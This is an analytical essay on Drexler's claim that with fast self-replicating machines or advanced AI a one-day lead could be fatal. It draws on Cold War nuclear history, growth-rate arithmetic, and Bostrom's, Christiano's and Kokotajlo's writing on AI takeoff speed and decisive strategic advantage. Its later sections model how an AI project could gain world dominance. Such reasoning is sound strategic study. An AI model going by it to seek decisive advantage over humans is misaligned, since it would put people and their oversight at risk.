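# When a One-Day Lag Could Be Fatal: Fast Replicators, Advanced AI and Strategic Stability

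## The claim and the terms it uses

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to attack first or to race for new arms. The United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cold War without fighting each other directly, although one was often years ahead in a particular weapon. In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that a state could not safely fall that far behind in two future technologies, self-replicating machines and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

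Drexler makes the argument in a single paragraph of *Engines of Creation*, under the heading "Balance of Power" in chapter 12. He grants that a country could once fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With swift replicators or advanced AI, however, "a lag of a single day could be fatal", so a stable balance seems too much to hope for. He gives no calculation there to support the figure of one day, and he does not describe what the leading side would do with that day.

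The book came out in the spring of 1986, according to the Foresight Institute, in *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*; Drexler co-founded the institute at the same time to advance the book's themes. The rivals he had in mind were the Western democracies and the Soviet bloc, whose balance had by then kept a measure of peace for four decades. Chapter 12 is a search for a strategy, and he reaches the balance of power by elimination. He rejects a ban on research, partly because biochemistry and computing lead to the dangerous technologies in small steps, with no natural place to stop. He also rejects an all-out Western programme. It would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret, and the Soviet leadership would surely see it as a great threat. Two camps advancing side by side looks like the moderate choice after that, since it seems only to prolong an arrangement that had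 worked. Drexler thought the resemblance deceptive. (His own preference was for the democracies to keep a lead and use it to build defences.)

### Swift replicators and advanced AI

An *assembler* is a molecular machine, proposed by Drexler, that would build products, including more assemblers, by placing atoms or molecules. Its closest natural counterpart is the ribosome, which the Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* describes as a molecular machine that makes proteins following instructions from a cell's genes. Unlike a ribosome, which makes only proteins, an assembler would be general-purpose.

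A *replicator* is a machine that can build copies of itself from raw materials, much as a bacterium turns nutrient broth into more bacteria. An assembler becomes a replicator once it has the instructions and supplies to make another assembler. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's description of a replicator as a factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms on the outside that put together the copy. A version with a million atoms could have as many as ten thousand moving parts. Drexler gave a copying time of 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes, which is what "swift" means here. Unlike an ordinary arms factory, a replicator makes more factories as well as arms, so its copying time sets the pace at which a country's whole output can rise.

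Drexler and others later abandoned the microscopic version. The Foresight Institute reports that further analysis showed swarms of tiny replicating assemblers to be far from the most efficient way to manufacture with atomic precision, and that the favoured design became a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven. In principle, this change does not affect the claim about lag, which requires only that productive machinery of some size multiply quickly. Whether any such machinery can multiply quickly enough is a separate question.

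Drexler took advanced AI to mean programs that automate scientific inquiry and engineering, which he called engines of design. He left the question of machine consciousness open. The institute's glossary calls the engineering half of this "automated engineering": a computer system produces detailed designs from broad specifications with little or no human help. For example, an air force would specify the range and speed it wants from an interceptor and receive the drawings. At the end of chapter 11, Drexler imagines defences whose designs rest on the equivalent of a million-year lead in technology. No lead could be that long in calendar time, so the figure makes sense only as a measure of engineering work, which fast machines would complete in a short time.

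Replicators would increase the quantity of hardware, and AI would improve its design. Drexler usually treats the two together, but his sentence joins them with "or", which implies the stronger claim that either technology alone could make a day's delay fatal. But a country with superb designs and ordinary factories would still have to wait for the factories to build its weapons, at least where those weapons are physical objects.

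### Lag, gap and the vocabulary of war

A *lag* (or, from the other side, a lead) is the time between one side reaching a technical capability and its rival reaching it. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the Soviet lag was about four years. A *capability gap* is the ratio between what the two sides can do at the same moment. If one country can build 200 missiles a month and its rival 100, the gap is two to one, whether the rival needs a week or ten years to catch up.

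Drexler's claim makes sense only if "lag" and "gap" mean different things. The day in his sentence is a lag, but the gap is what would destroy a country, and the rate of growth determines how large a gap a one-day lag produces. People often use the two words interchangeably, which does little harm when the world is changing slowly.

The remaining terms come from the study of war and deterrence. Strategic stability has two parts. *First-strike stability* means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It is low when each side keeps its missiles on open launch pads within the other's reach, since a side that waits may lose its missiles before it can fire them. *Arms-race stability* means that neither side gains by suddenly expanding its forces. It is high when each side could already destroy the other several times over, because another hundred warheads would give it no advantage.

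First-strike stability between nuclear powers usually rests on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A missile submarine that the enemy cannot find provides this capability, even if every base at home is destroyed.

A state makes a *preemptive attack* because it believes the other side is about to attack. Israel gave this reason for destroying Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue over how close an Egyptian attack was. A state makes a *preventive attack* because it expects the other side to become too strong later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. The difference matters here because fast technology could create the preventive motive even between countries that have no quarrel.

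The last term, *decisive strategic advantage*, is newer than Drexler's book. It is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state would have one if it could disable every other country's nuclear forces in an afternoon without losing a city of its own.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the paragraph from chapter 12 expands into an argument:

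1. States survived technological lags of several years because military capability changed slowly.
2. Replicators or advanced AI could make capability grow so fast that a short lag means a large capability gap.
3. The side in front could turn a large gap into a decisive strategic advantage before its rival catches up.
4. States that expect this have reason to strike first or to race.

Therefore a balance of technology would not be stable.

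Drexler never lays out the argument this way, and his text supports some steps better than others. For the first premise, he says that past lags were survivable but doesn't explain why. The second rests on his earlier account of replicators and automated engineering. The third appears a few pages before the paragraph on balance, in a comparison of the new technologies with nuclear weapons. He writes that nuclear weapons can smash armies and spread terror but cannot occupy territory or rule people directly. He says an aggressive state with replicators and AI could do both, even against a population determined to resist, but he doesn't argue for this claim about what such weapons would be good for.

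The fourth premise has the clearest support in the chapter. Drexler warns that if the West developed these technologies in a secret military programme, Soviet analysts would fear a subtle but decisive weapon. Depending on the circumstances, their leaders might then choose to "attack while they still could", which is a preventive attack in the terms above. He adds that even a perfectly equal balance could be dangerous, using the image of two gunmen facing each other. This second objection to the balance of power does not depend on anyone lagging.

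Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit made the argument without the Soviet Union in their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*. One chapter, which appears on the Foresight Institute's site as *Policy and Prospects*, contains a fictional scenario in which Japan builds the first device for placing molecules. A French laboratory soon follows with an assembler, and the United States catches up a year later. The countries have been allies for years and none seems particularly hostile, but trade quarrels keep the research secret. Military planners, who have to consider capabilities more than intentions, begin to run war games. They find more and more ways for the leading power to make "a safe, preemptive move" against everyone else. Defences look possible in principle, "but not in time". The story ends in the middle of an arms race, while negotiations continue.

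It is a story, so it cannot count as evidence that states would behave like this, but it does show that the reasoning works without an ideological enemy. Two of its details also help clarify the 1986 claim. First, it uses "preemptive" for a move against countries that plan no attack, though the exact word is "preventive". Second, the year-long American lag does no damage when it occurs, because the early machines make only small quantities of sensors and electronic devices. Some of these are useful even at a hundred dollars per molecule, but they don't enable conquest. The strategists are alarmed about the mature technology. Drexler's single day therefore has to refer to a lag in reaching *swift* replicators, or AI of comparable power. A country could trail by much more than a day in the first crude versions without losing anything vital.

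### How the premises can fail

Each premise can be false while the others hold. If past lags were survivable mainly because both sides could retaliate, and the slow pace of change mattered little, faster growth alone would not remove what kept the laggard safe. If raw materials, energy or testing hold replicators and AI to a pace of years, a day's lag will matter as little as it did in 1986. Even if growth is as fast as Drexler feared, the third premise could fail because a country with far fewer factories could still have a few submarines that nobody can find.

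The first three premises, if true, are enough to show that a short lag could be fatal, but not that anyone would start a war or a race over it. A government might not notice that it was behind, or might judge a first strike more dangerous than waiting. So Drexler needs the fourth premise, about how governments respond to what they expect, to get from a fatal lag to an unstable balance. Because this premise depends only on expectations, leaders who wrongly believe in fast growth and decisive advantage have the same motive to strike as leaders who are right. Engineering evidence against the second premise would therefore make the world safer only if the people in charge knew of it and trusted it.

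"Could be fatal" asserts a possibility without giving a date or probability, which is consistent with the method of *Engines of Creation*. Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making foundation, published notes of a conversation with Drexler that describe the book as an attempt to estimate the boundary between what seems likely to be possible in the future and what does not. The Foresight Institute similarly says that physical law sets limits that commercially and militarily important technologies will eventually approach, but that nobody can predict with confidence how, when or at what cost.

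Drexler is not always this restrained. Just before the sentence about the single day, he writes that the coming breakthroughs "will be too abrupt and destabilizing" for the old balance to continue. This is a bold forecast, and he opens the same chapter by admitting that claims about politics are less certain than claims about what is technologically possible. A reader can accept the possibility without accepting the forecast.

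Even the possibility of a fatal lag would still worry a defence ministry. Suppose its planners put the chance at one in twenty. No government would ignore a risk of that size to its survival, and it might well spend heavily to avoid falling behind, which is enough to start a race. Whether it would also strike first depends on the likely consequences. If an attack would almost certainly bring nuclear retaliation, waiting is much safer, since it leaves a nineteen in twenty chance of survival.

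## Why states survived lags of several years

The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so on 29 August 1949. During those four years, only the United States had a weapon with which a single aircraft could destroy a city. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept everything it had won in the war. It backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and four months later it blockaded West Berlin.

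The case supports Drexler's remark that states once survived lags of several years. The first premise, that they survived *because* military capability changed slowly, is less clearly true. Slow change explains much of their survival until about 1949, but much less of it afterwards.

### A monopoly with very few bombs

The United States had two atomic bombs in its stockpile in 1945 and thirteen in 1947. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are outside estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

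| Year | American weapons | Total American yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 150 |

CNDP and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* both put the American nuclear stockpile at 110 weapons in 1948, while the declassified series puts it at 50. The declassified series is better supported, since Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, traces it to an official release by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary in 1993. On either count, the stockpile was small for most of the American nuclear monopoly.

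The bombs were also weak by later standards. Dividing total yield by the number of bombs gives an average of about 20 kilotons in 1946, roughly the force of the Nagasaki bomb, compared with about 200 kilotons in 1954. And a bomb in stock was not always ready for use. When the Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Truman in April 1947, it had no fully assembled bombs.

In September 1945 the Army Air Forces had asked for far more, at least 123 bombs and preferably 466. The stock passed the lower number in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and the higher one in 1952. The main bottleneck was fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a few huge plants produced slowly. In the spring of 1948 American scientists tested a design that got 75 percent more yield from the same material. The first mass-produced bomb went into production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet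 test. Money was also short. According to *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), the planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, with only $15 billion planned for the year after.

Delivery was a second constraint. The bomb was so large and heavy that only a B-29 could carry it, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* adds that even the B-29 needed modifications and a specially trained crew. Military Wiki counts 46 of these modified aircraft, plus another 19. The B-29 was too slow to escape jet fighters and could not reach Soviet targets from the continental United States, according to Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36*, and the longer-range B-36 only began entering service in 1948. American planners therefore needed bases abroad. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes the first plan for a war with the Soviet Union, code-named Pincher,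 in which the bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none had been modified to carry atomic bombs.

The 1949 Harmon Report, written by a committee for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assessed the likely effects of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. In Gentile's summary, the attacks would have destroyed 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without much weakening the public's will to fight, and might even have strengthened it. The United States had fewer than seventy bombs until some time in the winter of 1948–49, so for most of its atomic monopoly it could not have carried out even this attack, which its own experts did not expect to win the war.

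### Soviet armies and American estimates

The Soviet Union also had a large army in the middle of Europe. American planners thought it could easily overrun most of the western half of the continent. A common estimate for 1950 was 12 Western divisions against 175 Soviet-led ones. Many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but the planners worked from the estimate. In Pincher, they assumed that American forces would withdraw from Europe. By 1948 they planned a fighting retreat instead, in which American and British troops would try to hold the Rhine.

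Western Europe was in effect a hostage, because the United States could have burned Soviet cities but would probably have lost Paris while doing so, and the bomb was of little use for getting Paris back. The United States also could not have governed the Soviet Union afterwards with bombers alone. The Pincher planners expected the United States to mobilise for a ground invasion during the air attack, although they hoped the bombing might make an invasion unnecessary. Domination would have required an army on the scale of the one the United States had in 1945 and had just demobilised.

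American leaders also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis written at the US Air Force's Air University, recounts that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected it to last at least twenty years. As late as 1948, Groves wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to build a bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos, where the American bomb was designed, had said in September 1945 that other countries could probably build one within a few years. They were right, partly because the Soviet Union had spies, including at least two at Los Alamos by January 1945. Brow thinks Soviet scientists would have succeeded without the spies, but would have taken longer.

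A government that expects to be the only one with a weapon for twenty years has no reason to hurry. The planners Gentile studied also believed that Soviet leaders would avoid a major war for several years, and that if one happened, it would be through miscalculation. So for much of the monopoly, Americans who shared Groves's view saw no deadline and no immediate threat.

### The debate over preventive war

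Some people did see a deadline. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb and later advised the government, thought war with the Soviet Union was certain and would be far worse once both sides had nuclear weapons. After his death in 1957, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying, roughly, that anyone willing to bomb the Russians tomorrow ought to do it today, and at one o'clock rather than five. In the years after 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use the threat of war to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and should be prepared to fight if it refused.

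Similar ideas circulated inside the government. Gentile found them in plans, lectures and memoranda throughout the period:

- The official board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, called offensive measures the only generally effective defence. It wanted the armed forces to be ready to use them before an enemy could do serious damage. When the Joint Chiefs forwarded the board's report to the White House, they bracketed these paragraphs for Truman's attention and made no attempt to discredit them.
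- General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, held that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended for America's destruction.
- Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in August 1950 that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace."

The board was mostly concerned with an attack already in preparation, which would make its proposal preemptive in the terms used here. Anderson's argument was purely preventive. Soon after Matthews's speech, Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff relieved him of his post.

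Truman never adopted the idea. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against reading too much into this remark, because Truman's recollection reflected a theory of deterrence that developed after 1950. At the time, American planners aimed to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, and a first strike fitted easily into their plans. Even so, no president ordered one, and the general who publicly recommended it lost his job.

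Matthews and Anderson both spoke out in 1950, after the Soviet test had ended the American monopoly. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), an article on the nuclear balance from 1949 to 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that many American officials saw their superiority as slipping away, and that interest in acting before it disappeared was much more widespread than people later remembered. In a memorandum of September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had rejected preventive war in its basic security policy. An encyclopedia article, *Arms Control*, dates the first Soviet aircraft able to carry bombs to America to about the same time.

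In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to achieve one, during its nuclear monopoly and for some time after it. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and then threatened, or carried out, a first strike on any rival's nuclear industry. The political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) examines why it did not.

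For 1945 to 1948, the stockpile figures are evidence against the stronger version of this view. A country with thirteen bombs, few aircraft to carry them and no means of holding the Rhine could not dominate its rivals, whatever its president wanted. The view is more plausible for 1952, when the United States had 841 weapons to the Soviet Union's 50 or so, and Soviet bombers could hardly have reached American cities except on one-way flights. An American attack then might have set the Soviet nuclear programme back by years, although that is far short of domination. It would still have put Western Europe at risk, and American intelligence knew too little about Soviet forces to be sure of finding all the bombs. So the United States was probably strongest relative to the Soviet Union several years after it lost its monopoly, and restraint does explain part of what happened then.

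### Later races

Other Cold War lags were also substantial. One was longer than the atomic monopoly, and the United States was not always ahead.

| Technology and milestone | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
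| Intercontinental missile, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite, first in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, first deployed | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |

Bostrom's list in the same chapter includes all five races and adds human spaceflight. He gives only the year of each event, which is too imprecise for the satellite race, because events dated 1957 and 1958 could be anywhere from a day to almost two years apart.

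The measured lag can depend on which milestone is used. Brow puts the hydrogen-bomb lag at about nine months by counting the Soviet test of August 1953. That device yielded around 400 kilotons, while the American one had yielded more than 10 megatons. The Soviet Union did not test a comparable two-stage design until November 1955. The milestone also affects which country counts as first to have an intercontinental missile, because the Soviet Union flew one first but the United States had one on alert a few weeks before the Soviet Union did, in the autumn of 1959.

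The Soviet Union stayed four or five years behind the United States in number of weapons long after it had caught up in weapons research. It had about as many weapons in 1952 as the United States had in 1948, and about as many in 1956 as the United States had in 1951.

Norris describes American leads in the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy, and says that the Soviet Union eventually matched every one. He concludes that the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor take advantage of it. This is good evidence that states could survive long lags, but weaker evidence of why they did. In every race in the table except the first, the atomic monopoly, the country that was behind already had its own nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union could wait five years for multiple warheads because it already had enough single-warhead missiles to destroy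 the United States, and this would have been true however quickly the Americans developed the new type.

### Radar and stealth

Brow asked how long a country keeps a technological advantage. He compared the atomic bomb with early-warning radar in the Second World War and with stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect. His answers range from about nine months for British radar in 1940 to nearly twenty years for American stealth, with the atomic monopoly in between.

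In the radar case, German sets were smaller, more mobile and more accurate than British ones, and had a longer range. But the British had connected their stations to a central command that sent fighters up only when German bombers were on the way, whereas German units worked separately, each using its own radar. The German signals chief, General Wolfgang Martini, had reports of the 12-metre British signal but could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. A German intelligence survey of British air power in July 1940 did not mention the radar network. Britain's advantage ended when the Allies went on the offensive and Germany turned its own equipment into a working air-defence system. Nine months is a generous estimate, since historians usually date the Battle of Britain from July to October 1940.

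The American advantage in stealth lasted much longer. American intelligence was confident of a lead by 1984, and the Air Force kept the programme so secret that rivals did not know the problem had been solved. In the 1991 Gulf War the F-117 made up 2.5 percent of the attacking force but struck 31 percent of the first day's targets. China and Russia studied that war and built layered defences to keep American forces at a distance. Brow dates the end of the advantage to 2002, when a Washington think tank published its first papers on these defences. The date is arbitrary, and he admits that the end is hard to fix. Some of the twenty years were also due to the lack of a serious competitor, because the Soviet Union, the rival for which the United States designed stealth, collapsed in 1991 without ever facing it in combat.

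Three cases are too few for a general rule, and Brow calls his conclusion, "it depends," wholly unsatisfying. But the cases show that the side behind can recover without catching up. China and Russia reduced the American advantage with air defences before either had a comparable stealth fleet. Germany was behind in organisation, which laboratory research could not have fixed.

### Which protections depend on slow technology

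Slow production is the cause that best fits Drexler's premise. The American stockpile took seven years to grow from two bombs to 841. If it had taken seven weeks, the Soviet Union would have faced the 1952 arsenal in the autumn of 1945, four years before it had a bomb of its own. The premise is surely right that a lag matters more when production is faster, though how much more is a question of arithmetic.

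The pace of technology only partly explains slow delivery. Faster factories would have built more modified bombers, and faster engineering would have produced the B-36 sooner. But until the B-36 was available, the Air Force would still have needed airfields in Britain and Egypt, and the consent of the governments that controlled them.

Whether a lagging state can respond in time depends partly on whether its countermeasures already exist. The Soviet army was in Germany before the first atomic test, so faster American progress could not have made it arrive too late. Similarly, a nuclear arsenal already in place when the other side makes its next advance would not need years of preparation, though it could still become obsolete if the new weapons were good enough. New countermeasures do take years to prepare. China and Russia had about a decade after the Gulf War to work on their defences,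 and a rival advancing much faster than the United States did in the 1990s might not have left them that long.

Copying and spying shortened the Soviet lag but did not eliminate it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union then spent four years finding uranium, building reactors and producing plutonium. A stolen design can reach another country in a day, so with much faster production, a state that stole one would also have a working copy much sooner. It would still start later than the owner, and if a day's delay were fatal, even excellent spying might not be enough.

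Political restraint does not depend directly on the speed of technology. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe. The paper argues against current American nuclear policy, and its argument is most convincing for the years when the Soviet Union could retaliate. Before that, there were other reasons for restraint. A first strike would have killed huge numbers of civilians, violated a strong American belief that the country does not strike first, and probably ended Western Europe's freedom. A faster technology would not change the moral objection, but it could weaken the practical ones if it offered a quick victory with few deaths. It would certainly leave less time to think. Truman could put off the question of preventive war for years, and for much of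 that time Groves was telling people that there was no hurry.

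## How growth rates turn a short lag into a large gap

In 1952 the Soviet Union was still four years behind the United States in number of nuclear weapons. The American stockpile had grown about seventeenfold in those four years, so the gap was about seventeen to one. Whenever one rival follows another along the same path, the ratio between them equals the factor by which the leader grew during the lag, so a one-day lag leaves a large gap only if the leader grows a great deal in one day.

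### Steady doubling

Suppose the capability of two countries grows exponentially with a doubling time T, and one country follows the other with a lag L. Capability here means any quantity of which more is better. During the lag the leader goes through L/T doublings, so

gap = 2^(L/T)

The size of the gap depends only on the ratio of lag to doubling time. A one-day lag with daily doubling produces the same gap as a twenty-year lag with doubling every twenty years.

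| Lag | Doubling time | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 20 years | 1.15 |
| 4 years | 1 year | 16 |
| 1 day | 120 days | 1.006 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 |
| 1 day | 7.2 hours | 10 |
| 1 day | 3.6 hours | 100 |

The top row roughly matches an ordinary economy, whose output grows by 3.5 percent a year and doubles in about twenty years. A country four years behind has 87 percent of the leader's output, and better generals or a larger army could easily outweigh the difference. The second row is close to the growth of nuclear stockpiles in the early 1950s, so some military capabilities grew quickly even when whole economies grew slowly.

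If a country's capability doubled every 120 days, it would grow about eightfold a year, which would already be extraordinary. Yet a country one day behind would still have 99.4 percent of the leader's capability. For a one-day lag to produce a tenfold gap, the leader's capability would have to double every 7.2 hours.

Drexler does not say how large a gap would be fatal. The lag that produces a given gap is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap, which is 1 for a twofold gap, 3.3 for a tenfold gap and 6.6 for a hundredfold gap. A hundredfold gap therefore takes only twice as long a lag as a tenfold one. People who disagree widely about how much superiority wins a war can still agree, to within a factor of two or three, about how fast growth would have to be for a given lag to be fatal.

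### Growth that speeds up

The doubling time may itself shrink. An online textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast AI takeoff in which capabilities double every month, then every week, then every day. In the simplest curve of this kind, capability is proportional to 1/r, where r is the time remaining before some limit date. Capability doubles each time r halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

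A follower on the same curve reaches its own limit date one lag later than the leader. When the leader has r left, the follower has r + L, and

gap = (r + L)/r = 1 + L/r

| Time before the leader's limit date | Leader's next doubling takes | Gap with a one-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.003 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 1.02 |
| 10 days | 5 days | 1.1 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 2 |
| 2.7 hours | 1.3 hours | 10 |

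Here the relative gap grows, nearly all of it at the end, whereas with steady doubling it stays constant. Ten days before the limit date, a follower one day behind still has 91 percent of the leader's capability, and an observer might reasonably call the two sides equal. The gap reaches tenfold only when the leader is within about 2.7 hours of the date.

No real quantity can follow this curve all the way, because it becomes infinite on the limit date. A one-day lag leads to a tenfold gap only if growth stays on the curve until about 2.7 hours before that date. This may be less demanding than it sounds, because the leader's capability grows about 540-fold, or nine doublings, between sixty days before the date and that point. Whether nine doublings are possible depends on the technology, but the number isn't absurd.

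### When growth reaches a ceiling

Drexler's replicator copies itself every 1,000 seconds, so its population would double about 86 times in a day. If that rate held steady, the leader would have about 10^26 times as many replicators as a rival one day behind. It would run out of raw materials, energy or room long before reaching that number.

Suppose both sides can grow only to the same maximum. The leader reaches it and stops, and the follower catches up one lag later. With a one-day lag and a doubling time of 7.2 hours, the gap is tenfold when the leader stops, falls to about threefold after twelve hours, and closes after twenty-four. On the accelerating curve, it falls more slowly at first, to 5.5-fold after twelve hours, but also closes after a day. In practice, growth would probably slow gradually, so the gap would close after about one lag.

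A leader that wants to use its superiority must act within that window, and often within a small part of it. If it needs to be at least five times as strong as its rival, it has only the first 7.2 hours in the steady case. Faster growth makes more of the window usable. With hourly doubling and a high enough ceiling, the gap starts at a factor of about 17 million and stays above ten for nearly twenty-one hours. But the window is never longer than the lag, however fast the growth. A low ceiling also limits the gap, because a leader that can grow only a hundredfold in total can never be more than a hundred times ahead of a rival that started level with it.

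Without a ceiling, the leader has no such deadline. If both sides keep doubling at the same rate, a two-to-one lead this week will still be two to one next year, so the leader can take its time unless it fears spies or a faster rival. Waiting doesn't help the follower, whereas with a ceiling it would catch up one lag after the leader stopped growing, if it survived that long.

This assumes that each side has its own supply of whatever sets the ceiling. If both depend on the same ore deposits, the leader could take all the ore before the follower arrives, which would make a temporary gap permanent.

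### Unequal growth, copying and size

The formulas also assume that both sides grow equally fast, start with the same resources, and copy nothing from each other. Real rivals would meet none of these conditions exactly.

Small differences in growth rate quickly matter more than a short lag. If two countries start with equal strength on the same day, and one doubles its strength every 10 days and the other every 11, the faster one is about ten times as strong after a year. If the faster country instead starts a day late, it catches up eleven days after the slower one started. A one-day lag can be fatal only if the leader can use it before differences in growth rate outweigh it.

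Copying shortens the lag. A country three months behind in a technology that doubles every week faces a gap of about 8,000 to one if it works on its own. If it steals the leader's latest design and needs a week to put it to use, it is effectively one week behind and the gap is two to one.

The gap also depends on starting resources. If the follower starts with four times as many factories as the leader and both double daily, a one-day lag still leaves the follower with twice as many. A fourfold advantage equals two doublings, so it offsets a forty-year lag when doubling takes twenty years, but only a two-day lag when doubling takes one day. Faster growth therefore makes a country's size matter less relative to its timing. A large country might ignore a small rival's head start today, but it could not if both were doubling every few hours.

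Treating capability as a single number is also a problem. An ironclad warship of 1860 could sink a wooden fleet that had cost far more, so a modest gap in output can mean an enormous gap in fighting power. But even a large lead in output can give little advantage against hidden submarines.

### Bostrom on takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly compares the length of an AI takeoff with the leads in past technological races. A takeoff is his term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Katja Grace's (2014) summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 7*, gives his range for the leads in past races as a few months to a few years.

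If a takeoff lasts a few days and the leading project is a few months ahead, the leader will finish before the runner-up starts. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it together, and a lead of a few months will leave only a small gap. Takeoffs of months or years could produce either outcome. Bostrom adds that if progress accelerates, a runner-up may have started its own takeoff and still be far less capable when the leader finishes. The accelerating curve above shows this, with the gap opening near the end.

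The argument is more cautious than Drexler's because it relies only on leads of ordinary length. For a one-day lead to have the same effect, the whole takeoff would have to take about a day, or most of its growth would have to come in the last day.

The lead a group needs also depends on its size. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's summary, argued that new technologies usually spread across the world or at least across a wartime coalition. A small group tends to sell what it has invented, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That is about thirteen doublings, so the team would need a lead of about thirteen years if capability doubled annually, or thirteen days if it doubled daily. Christiano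 thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A superpower would need far fewer doublings because it starts with a much larger share of the world's resources.

Bostrom based his estimate of typical leads on races such as those for the atomic bomb and the satellite, which moved at the speed of human research. Grace points out that early in a takeoff, most of the improvement in the leading AI comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving quickly too. If so, leads might be shorter than they were in the twentieth century.

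### Kokotajlo's conjecture and his retraction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could let one project dominate. He started from Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Navies were one example, since the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, he reasoned, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times faster.

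He conjectures that the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. This follows from the formula for steady doubling if the gap needed for dominance stays the same, because the lead is then a fixed number of doublings. Thirty years is about 11,000 days, so for Drexler's one-day lag to matter as much as thirty years did in the industrial era, progress would have to be about 11,000 times faster. If progress were a hundred times faster, which is Christiano's upper figure, the dangerous lag would be nearly four months.

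The historical claim is open to doubt because no great power ever had a thirty-year lead over all the others, so the evidence comes from imagined contests. One reader objected that if the Germany of 1939 had arrived in 1910, its tanks would have run out of fuel, because Europe could not yet have supplied such an army. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed. The same reader mentioned the American invasion of Afghanistan, where a very large technological lead did not prevent a political defeat. These objections make the thirty-year figure uncertain, but even if the true figure were sixty, the required lead would still shrink in proportion as growth sped up.

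Kokotajlo also had to show that a project could keep a lead long enough to use it. He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, and that a project with rich backers could survive for years without selling its inventions. In his scenario, the leader begins one year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through. He equates that six-month lead with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, which looks like a slip, because six months at ten to a hundred times the old speed equals only 5 to 50 years. The low end of that corrected range is well short of the thirty years his argument requires.

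In January 2021 he withdrew the argument for a different reason. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a project's lead in ideas, meaning discoveries it keeps to itself, with its lead in time.

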